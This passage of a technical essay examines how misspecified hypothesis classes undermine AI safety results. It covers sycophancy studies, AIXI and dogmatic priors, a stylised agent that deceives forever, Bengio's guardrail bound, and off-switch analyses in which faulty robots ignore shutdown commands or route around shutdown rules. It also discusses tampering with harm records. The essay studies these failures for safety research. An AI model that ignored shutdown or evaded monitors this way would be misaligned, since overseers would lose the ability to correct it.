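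A better test would use a longer record, in which 54 of 90 agreements and nine of ten corrections won approval. The one-parameter agent would count 55 rounds in favor of agreement and 45 against, so it would agree. An agent with separate estimates would compare 60 percent with 90 percent and correct the user. Researchers could also ask the language model how often it expects each action to succeed. The rates of agreement and switching that Xu and colleagues report are not enough to distinguish between these agents.

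### Does sycophancy come from learning what users reward?

Xu and colleagues state in their appendix that training has already led current language models to conflate user satisfaction with agreement, but they assume this and do not test it. Other researchers have since looked more closely at where sycophancy comes from, and most of what they found doesn't require a one-parameter class.

Human approval favors agreement, but not by much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from 23.4 points in favor of agreement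 to 2.3 points against. Such data could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, which is roughly the mistake the theory depends on.

A reward that favors agreement can produce sycophancy even if the agent has no wrong model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then tune a language model to score well on it. In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the tuning, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is small, sycophancy grows when agreement earns more reward than correction on average.

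This analysis has no threshold of 0.5, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Suppose a language model starts out agreeing half the time, and every correction gets a reward of 0.9 and every agreement 0.6. With β = 2, the rate of agreement falls to 35 percent. It falls just as far if the rewards are 0.6 and 0.3. In the model of Xu and colleagues, if these figures are the chances of approval, an agent can stay with agreement under the first pair but not under the second. A higher average reward for correction isn't always enough in RLHF either, since under strong tuning a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can raise the rate of agreement despite its lower average reward.

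Shapira and colleagues also took many prompts containing a false claim and used public reward models to score 64 answers to each that agreed with the claim and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and selected the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. This supports the explanation based on rewards, although the selection doesn't involve an agent that learns about its users.

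Much of the sycophancy seems to exist before preference training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. After learning to follow instructions from examples, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The one-parameter theory could fit these results if the earlier stages gave the models a strong prior in favor of agreement, but it would still need to explain where that prior came from.

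Sycophancy can also arise without any reward for agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how one language model can pick up sycophancy from another through preference data unrelated to agreement. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a model may give too much weight to the user's opinion as evidence about the facts, which would be a mistake about the world rather than about what users reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

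### Do language models confuse approval with accuracy?

*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives fairly direct evidence of such confusion in reward models. It reports that every reward model tested favored users' wrong answers more than 24 percent of the time, and one did so 63 percent of the time. A simple adjustment to the reward models' internal activations could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct answers or causing other problems. But a reward model helps produce the language model's rewards, so its confusion affects p_S and p_H and does not show what the language model can believe about them.

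Language models seem to represent genuine and sycophantic agreement differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined questions the model could answer correctly, and compared its internal activity when it agreed with true claims (genuine agreement) and with false ones (sycophantic agreement). In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement looked almost identical, but by the middle layers the researchers could tell them apart almost perfectly. They could also increase sycophantic agreement, or suppress genuine agreement, with little effect on the other kind.

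Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, also found distinct representations in Llama-3-8B, but the intervention was less selective. Pushing the model's activity away from agreement in general cut sycophantic agreement by 89 percent and agreement with well-established facts by 14 percent. Much of the difference is probably due to method, since Buchan derived the intervention by comparing all agreement with all disagreement. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the effect of a user's stated opinion to a small number of components in the early layers. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

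This counts against the broad claim that language models can't tell agreement from accuracy, but it doesn't rule out the one-parameter class, which is about what users reward. A model could know that the earth is round and still believe that users who think otherwise will approve only if it agrees with them.

A model's assumptions about the user seem to affect its answers. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), strengthening a language model's internal assumption that the user wanted emotional support made its answers more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or guidance generally made them less validating. *Social Priors* (2026) found a modest correlation of 0.31 between an unmodified model's stated assumptions and validating answers, about half as strong as in the earlier work. The correlation disappeared in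 a version of the model trained to be antisocial.

These assumptions cover several different things a user might want, so they don't seem to fit on a single scale between agreement and honesty. To show that a language model has the one-parameter class, researchers would need to find that seeing corrections fail makes it expect more approval for agreeing, even when it has seen no new results from agreeing.

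## Can the hypotheses be made so rich that the truth is always among them?

If none of an agent's hypotheses puts the risk above 0.1, the obvious repair is to widen its model class. The most ambitious version gives the agent every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed this for prediction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter extended it to agents that act in 2000. The approach works very well for prediction, but nobody can build the resulting agent, and such an agent can behave badly forever even if the truth is among its hypotheses.

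### A mixture over all computable environments

An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. Solomonoff's idea is to include every computable rule ν with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A rule with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million, and a rule with a 30-bit program about one in a billion. The agent's forecast is the mixture

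ξ(x) = the sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x),

where x is a string of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. Hutter's agent, AIXI, takes whichever action has the highest expected future reward under ξ.

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true process some positive weight, however small. This condition excludes Freedman's infinite die, where the prior had weight all around the truth but none on it. It also rules out the failures that Doob's theorem allows, because those can occur only on a set of hypotheses with zero total weight, and every hypothesis in Solomonoff's class has positive weight.

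A grain of truth ensures that the agent's forecasts become correct. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the merging of opinions. If every event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under the agent's mixture, then, with true probability one, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) applies the theorem to the mixture over all computable processes.

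A grain of truth also limits the total error, as Sterkenburg proves. If the true process μ has weight w, the mixture includes the term w × μ(x), so ξ(x) is at least that large. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's cumulative log loss exceeds that of the truth by at most −log w, however long the data run. On average, this excess equals the sum of the KL divergences between the truth and the forecast in each round, so that sum is finite too. For a rule with a 20-bit program, the bound is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. When the true risk is 0.6, the agent capped at 0.1 averages 0.75 of excess loss per round, so its expected total passes 13.9 in 19 rounds.

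The limit on log loss holds on any data and relative to any hypothesis in the class, true or false. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) therefore argue that Solomonoff's predictor need not assume a computable world. It can compete with any computable predictor even if the world is not computable.

For an agent that acts, both guarantees cover only the actions it takes, so they do not help the agent that always plays safe learn about the risky action. The guarantee about AIXI's conduct also applies only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI can still do worse than other agents in a particular environment, including the real one.

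### Why the ideal predictor is outside its own class

An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic also shows that no computable predictor can have a finite loss limit against every computable hypothesis. For any computable predictor of a sequence of 0s and 1s, a program can compute the predictor's forecast in each round and output a digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it. The predictor loses at least one bit per round, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 rounds, while a hypothesis that contains the program loses nothing.

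Solomonoff's predictor has such a limit, so it is not computable and does not belong to the class of computable processes. A standard response widens the class to include programs that may never finish, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. The mixture over this wider class belongs to it, but a computer can only approximate the mixture's forecasts. The approximations eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they are close to the true forecasts.

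Giving the programs an oracle, a device that answers questions they cannot answer by computation, does not solve this problem if the oracle's answers are deterministic. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for programs with that oracle makes forecasts those programs cannot compute. Programs with a stronger oracle can compute them, but the stronger oracle also allows new hypotheses, so the problem returns.

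### When agents model each other

This might not matter to an agent that only forecasts the weather, but it matters if the environment contains another agent of the same kind. When two AIXI agents play a game, each faces an opponent that is not computable. Each agent's prior covers every computable opponent, but it is not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth about the other agent.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another along the path of play if each knows their own payoffs, plays a best response to their beliefs, and gives some prior weight, or "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. The hard part, which became known as the grain of truth problem, is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses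 to beliefs about that same set.

Some small sets of hypotheses work, such as the strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, a best response has the same form. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this stops being true if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected first may now want to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the set defects first and later cooperates.

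Simulation does not solve the problem, because if each player runs a copy of the other, each copy has to run a copy in turn, and the calculation never ends. Randomness is another problem. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the players could predict each other's choices perfectly, the player about to lose would switch. They therefore have to randomize, but a player who maximizes expected payoff will do so only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs break such ties with probability one, so the players fail to learn to predict each other.

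### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues' solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier. A program can query this oracle to find out whether another program, or the program itself, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. All the programs may use the same oracle. If the program in question always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

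Randomness avoids the paradox that defeats an ordinary oracle. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

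An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B, whose values V_A and V_B lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (V_A − V_B + 1)/2 has a probability above 1/2 of doing so, which is true exactly when A is better. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle must answer yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, and then the agent's action is random too. An agent that only maximizes its reward can therefore end up playing the mixed strategy that matching pennies requires.

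The oracle also assigns the probability left over by programs that never finish, so every program gives a complete forecast. Leike and colleagues prove that a program with access to the oracle can compute the forecasts of a mixture over all such programs, and that another can compute a best response to that mixture. The agent that uses this best response is therefore in its own class of hypotheses. An ordinary computer can also approximate one of these oracles, though again it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

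In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They constructed the set of strategies explicitly and proved that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young's result does not contradict this, because the new set of hypotheses is countable and cannot accommodate payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover games with such payoffs.

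All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, although they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) still describes the grain of truth problem as open, despite the progress with reflective oracles. The disagreement is probably about what counts as a natural class, since the theorems do not seem to be in dispute.

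Kusum explains another benefit of putting the predictor inside its own class. Suppose every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, and the ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn even the repetition. With a reflective oracle, we can construct a hybrid hypothesis that predicts the repetition on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. The hybrid belongs to the class, so the predictor's extra loss against it is finite. The two make identical forecasts on odd bits, so all of that extra loss comes from even bits, and the predictor must eventually learn the rule. Some proposals for agents without a true hypothesis build on the same idea of describing only part of the world.

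### An agent smaller than its world

Reflective oracles let an agent reason about its equals, but they still require unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis that is true.

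An agent might know a short description of the world, such as the laws of physics and the initial conditions, without being able to work out most of its consequences. Without those consequences, the agent cannot use Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives that description. Consider the hypothesis that the next bit is the 10^30th binary digit of π. It takes one line to write and makes a definite prediction, but an agent that cannot compute the digit does not know what that prediction is. When the bit arrives, the agent cannot tell whether to raise the hypothesis's weight or set it to zero.

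An assessor who says an agent's hypothesis class contains the truth must therefore specify whether the agent can calculate what the true hypothesis predicts. Safety proofs that assume realizability usually need the agent to be able to do this. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn common complaints about how AIXI handles being part of its world into theorems. They focus on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

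### The dogmatic prior

Even an agent with unlimited computing power and the true environment among its hypotheses may never learn to act well. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment, although people had once conjectured that it would, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly AIXI can fail.

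They start with any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however foolish. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 from then on, which they call going to hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

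where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because ξ gives every computable environment some weight. After rescaling, the threat ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). The agent's behavior follows in four steps.

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the threat never becomes less credible.
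2. Continuing with π is worth the same under ν and ξ. Call this value V.
3. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. On average, it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
4. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as V is greater than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent will stay with a policy that earns 0.02 per round even if another would earn nearly 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though random guessing would get half right.

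A preference for simple hypotheses does not exclude this prior, though it may look contrived. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs it. For prediction, changing the machine makes little difference in the long run, because it changes the limit on total error only by a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee. In the construction with ε = 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can simulate the original machine with only 7 extra bits of program. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the original one takes more bits, depending partly on how complicated π is, so protecting a simple bad policy takes relatively few.

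*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a reason for choosing one prior over another. It favors hypotheses that are accessible from what the learner already knows, and proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it has built-in information about the data. But this result is about prediction error, and a dogmatic agent can still predict its own experience well.

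Play between two agents can also fail to approach an equilibrium even when both priors contain a grain of truth. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing which game they are in. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the sequence, but its dogmatic prior makes any change look too dangerous. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that players know the game, so they cannot believe that a change will bring a punishment the game does not include.

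### The same conduct from a misspecified class

A version of the deception example makes it easier to compare a dogmatic prior with a wrong model class. Suppose the real risk of detection is 0.6, and the agent has learned this from experience, so it knows that deception earns −20 per round on average. It has never tried honesty and has two hypotheses about it. One is that honesty always pays 10, which is true. The other is that a single honest act leads to −100 in every round from then on. If the threat has weight q, honesty is worth

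10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

per round. This is less than −20 if q is above 30/110, or about 0.27. The agent then deceives forever, even though it may consider the threat less likely than not.

Two agents with misspecified classes would do the same. One is certain of the threat and has no other hypothesis about honesty. The other knows that honesty yields 10 but has no hypothesis in which the risk of detection is above 0.1.

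| | Dogmatic prior | Certain of the threat | Capped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the class? | Yes | No | No |
| Expected payoff from deception (actually −20) | −20 | −20 | 80 |
| Effect of one honest round that pays 10 | Switches to honesty | No hypothesis fits | None |

Comparing forecasts with results would expose the capped agent but neither of the others. The dogmatic agent and the one that is certain of the threat differ only in what they would do after an honest round. Since neither will choose an honest round, no record of deception, however long, can distinguish them.

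The dogmatic agent has an identification failure, and its behavior is a self-confirming equilibrium. One forced honest round corrects it because the agent expects punishment to start immediately. If it expected punishment only after 100 rounds of honesty, a single round would not disprove that belief, and the agent would go back to deceiving.

A rich class makes this failure possible, because it contains threats as well as the truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, proves a version of the theorem that gives every environment a twin with the threat added and puts most of the weight on the twins. Leike and Hutter note an important exception. An agent with a long enough horizon learns to act optimally if it considers only environments of a certain kind, in which it can always recover from a mistake, and its real environment is of that kind. But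 if some mistakes are permanent, the agent's class is misspecified, and the agent will not take care to avoid them.

### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would choose to. Leike and colleagues use a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a hypothesis and keeps to it for several rounds. These agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria even in unknown games, provided their hypothesis class contains the truth. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the agent instead takes a random action with a fixed probability. The paper also has to assume a grain of truth, so exploration is needed in addition to that assumption.

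Suppose the dogmatic agent in the deception example gives the threat a weight of 0.9. Under Thompson sampling, each draw has a 10 percent chance of selecting the true hypothesis, in which case the agent tries honesty. The chance that it still has not tried honesty after 50 draws is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Once it does, it learns that the threat was false and stops deceiving.

If the threat were real, the agent would walk into it just as quickly. Leike and Hutter warn that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The usual standard of long-run success does not penalize this, because it compares the agent's future rewards with the best it can still obtain from its current position. In a trap where every action earns nothing, any action is optimal.

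## What does a safety proof show if the real process is not in the assumed class?

No computer can run an agent that considers every computable environment, so a practical safety proof has to assume that some smaller class contains the real process. Three well-known results in AI safety make this assumption about different things. A bound on harm by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues assumes that the theories a monitoring program considers include the true one. The off-switch game assumes that a robot's beliefs about what a human wants allow for what the human actually wants. Guaranteed Safe AI assumes that the model an assessor uses to verify a system covers the system's real environment.

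### A bound on harm when nobody knows the true theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. The guardrail has a countable list of theories, each of which predicts observations and gives a probability of harm for every action. The researchers compare the list to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member foresees, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

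A guardrail that used every theory would block almost everything, so it excludes theories that the data have made implausible. The proof has to show that the guardrail is unlikely to exclude the true theory. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01, and let W be one divided by its current weight, so W starts at 100.

1. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the probability under the weighted mixture of all the theories. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by p(z)/m(z), and so multiplies W by m(z)/p(z).
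2. Each z really occurs with probability p(z), so the average multiplier is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z). This is the sum of m(z) over the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. W therefore never rises on average, whatever has happened so far.
3. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. If the chance were higher, and W were the price of a share, we could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at k times the price.
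4. With k = 20, W has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 2,000. With at least 95 percent probability, the true theory's weight therefore stays above 1/2,000, or 0.0005, forever.

The weights sum to one, so at most 2,000 theories can each have a weight of at least 1/2,000. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives. With at least 95 percent probability, this estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action. In general, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least δ times the true theory's prior weight. The observations don't have to be independent, so the proof also covers agents whose actions affect their data.

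Suppose the guardrail has two theories about the risky action in the running example: that it fails with probability 0.1, which has weight 0.99, and that it fails with probability 0.6, which has weight 0.01. The second theory is true, and the guardrail learns by watching other agents try the action. Four successes in a row, which have a 2.6 percent chance of occurring, would reduce the true theory's weight to about 0.0004, and the guardrail would drop it. Including longer sequences that have the same result, the guardrail drops the true theory about 3.9 percent of the time, which is within the 5 percent limit.

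The guarantee can make the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail with an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. The 1,024 theories had equal prior weight, so a 95 percent guarantee needs a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With a cut-off close to zero, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, and the agent earned little reward. With a high cut-off, the agent often caused explosions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 percent chance of harm. At intermediate cut-offs, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averaged the theories' estimates. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true theory is missing.

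### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, the proof shows only that its weight never falls below zero, so it gives no guarantee for any positive cut-off. Suppose the guardrail considers only risks of 0.05 and 0.1. Its estimate can never exceed 0.1, so no matter how many failures it sees, it will allow an action with a real risk of 0.6 unless it also blocks actions with an estimated risk of 0.1.

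More data do not necessarily help. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the weight concentrates on the best-fit theories as data accumulate. Those theories can understate the risk of a rare disaster, as Model 1 did in the earlier example. After the 1,000 observations there, a guardrail with a cut-off of 0.0005 would exclude Model 2, which gave the correct risk of disaster.

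*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note about the bound, objects that there is "no graceful degradation" when the true theory is missing. This is right about the theorem as stated, but a small change to the proof gives a weaker result for a theory that is nearly true. Suppose the real risk is 0.6 and the closest theory, with a prior weight of 0.01, puts it at 0.59. With 95 percent probability, this theory's weight always stays above 0.0005 times the ratio of its likelihood to that of the truth. The logarithm of this ratio falls by the KL divergence, about 0.0002, per observation on average. It falls by only about 0.2 after 1,000 observations, but by about 21 after 100,000, which lowers the guaranteed weight by a factor of roughly a billion. The theory may keep more than the guaranteed weight if it fits best. But if a theory that predicts harm less accurately fits the other data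 better, the guarantee eventually becomes too weak to be useful.

The note's main objection is that the assumption is circular, because checking it means verifying that the list contains a theory that is correct at the level of detail relevant to harm. According to the note, for a system used in open-ended settings, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

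That seems right for open-ended settings, but the proof is still useful when an assessor has good reason to think that one of 100 theories is correct without knowing which. This can happen, for example, when engineers understand all the ways a particular machine can fail. The theorem turns that limited knowledge into a bound on harm. The guardrail also doesn't need the exact truth, as long as one theory it keeps puts the risk at least as high as it really is. The note does not treat circularity as a refutation, and describes the assumptions as the frontier of the research.

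Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have nonzero prior weight. One problem they leave open is how to find bounds for partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly. Another is that a neural network could only approximate the theories' weights, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in the resulting estimates.

Ordinary data cannot distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights do not change. If the guardrail keeps both theories, it can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm. But if somebody does tamper with them, the new data will favor the theory about recorded harm.

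In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that has no stake in outcomes because its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. However, they measure danger by the Bayesian posterior, meaning what one could reasonably anticipate from the prior and the data, rather than by the real process. They acknowledge that this posterior can be mistaken if the model class is misspecified, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power.

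A predictor that accurately reported a posterior confined to risks below 0.1 would count as honest, even if the real risk was 0.6. The proof addresses the danger that a predictor might understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It does not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose hypotheses are about what a human wants. The robot has a plan worth U to the human, and it wants to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about U. It can carry out the plan immediately, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

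A rational human who knows U will allow the plan if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0). This is at least U and at least 0 whatever U is, so the same is true of the averages under the robot's belief:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can expect without consulting the human, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, because the human's decision then gives it useful information and waiting itself doesn't reduce the payoff.

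For example, suppose the plan is worth 100 if it is good and −100 if it is bad, and the robot thinks it is bad with probability q. Acting immediately is worth 100 − 200q, while waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 100 − 100q. Now suppose the human misjudges good and bad plans alike with probability e. Waiting is then worth

100(1 − q)(1 − e) − 100qe = 100(1 − q − e).

The robot prefers waiting to acting if and only if e is less than q, that is, if it thinks its own plan is more likely to be bad than the human is to misjudge it.

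| Robot's probability that the plan is bad | Act immediately | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 99 | 94 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve and the human errs mainly when little is at stake. They do not think a robot should always defer. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to humans with limited rationality who signal their preferences, and finds that the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

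A robot that is too unsure of its plans is not much use, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. In a version where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. They note that their model assumes the robot learns about U only from the human's decision, and that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. They left misspecified models to future work.

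### How a wrong class removes the incentive

The theorem holds whatever the plan's real value is, because it concerns only the robot's beliefs. But the robot has a reason to wait only if it believes the plan might be harmful. If U is positive under every hypothesis, max(U, 0) always equals U, so waiting and acting have the same expected value. Acting immediately is then better if delay loses any value or if the human might stop a good plan.

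Suppose the robot is the agent capped at 0.1, which values the risky action at between 80 and 100 when it is really worth −20. If waiting reduces the value by 1, the robot acts immediately and loses 20 on average, although the human would have switched it off if asked. A command to stop would not change its decision, because the robot has no hypothesis under which the human has a good reason to give that command and so treats it as a mistake.

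Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can have this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an AI system share a reward function that only the human fully knows. Carey's system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is known only to the human and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the system uses 2 + 52θ instead.

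With the error, the risky action appears to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 percent of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so it loses 50. Even if it makes the best choice in every other case, its expected reward is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then gives the system a chance to shut down for a reward of 0 before the loss occurs. The faulty system ignores a shutdown command because it still expects at least 2 from continuing. A hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands solves this problem. The human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

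This depends on the system being unable to get around the rule. If the faulty system can reach the same result by a route where the rule does not apply, it will do so. Carey considers compensating the system for a shutdown with the reward it would otherwise have expected. That works if taking the detour slightly lowers the system's expected reward, but not if it slightly raises it.

Earlier theorems about deference do not cover these cases because they assume the system has the correct posterior over θ, which a faulty reward function or prior rules out. Carey mainly argues that designers want an off switch precisely for cases where they have made an error elsewhere. The argument seems convincing, and it applies to much more than sign errors. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior or reward function is wrong.

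Testing the system's predictions first would not catch every such error. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a system follow the human's recommendations for a trial period, and keep following them permanently if it predicts them poorly. Carey imagines a system that treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the system predicts that choice perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad one every time.

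*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggested, or a bug, as Carey argued. Comparing e with q shows why both can be right. Disobedience is useful if the robot really is less likely to be wrong than the human, and dangerous if it only appears so because the class is misspecified. The robot makes the same calculation in both cases, so an assessor can't tell from its disobedience which one applies.

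*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the agent defer through its utility function rather than through uncertainty about preferences. The function has five parts: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, being truthful, avoiding irreversible effects and performing the task. Deference has so much weight that no gain from the task can outweigh it. A sign error in the task reward, like Carey's, would therefore not stop the agent from deferring as long as the reward stayed within the assumed range, but a sign error in the deference part could.

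Nayebi also proves a guarantee that weakens with the size of the error. Suppose the learned utility function differs from the intended one by at most ε_model in every situation, and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. In the one-round game, the probability that the agent fails to defer, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

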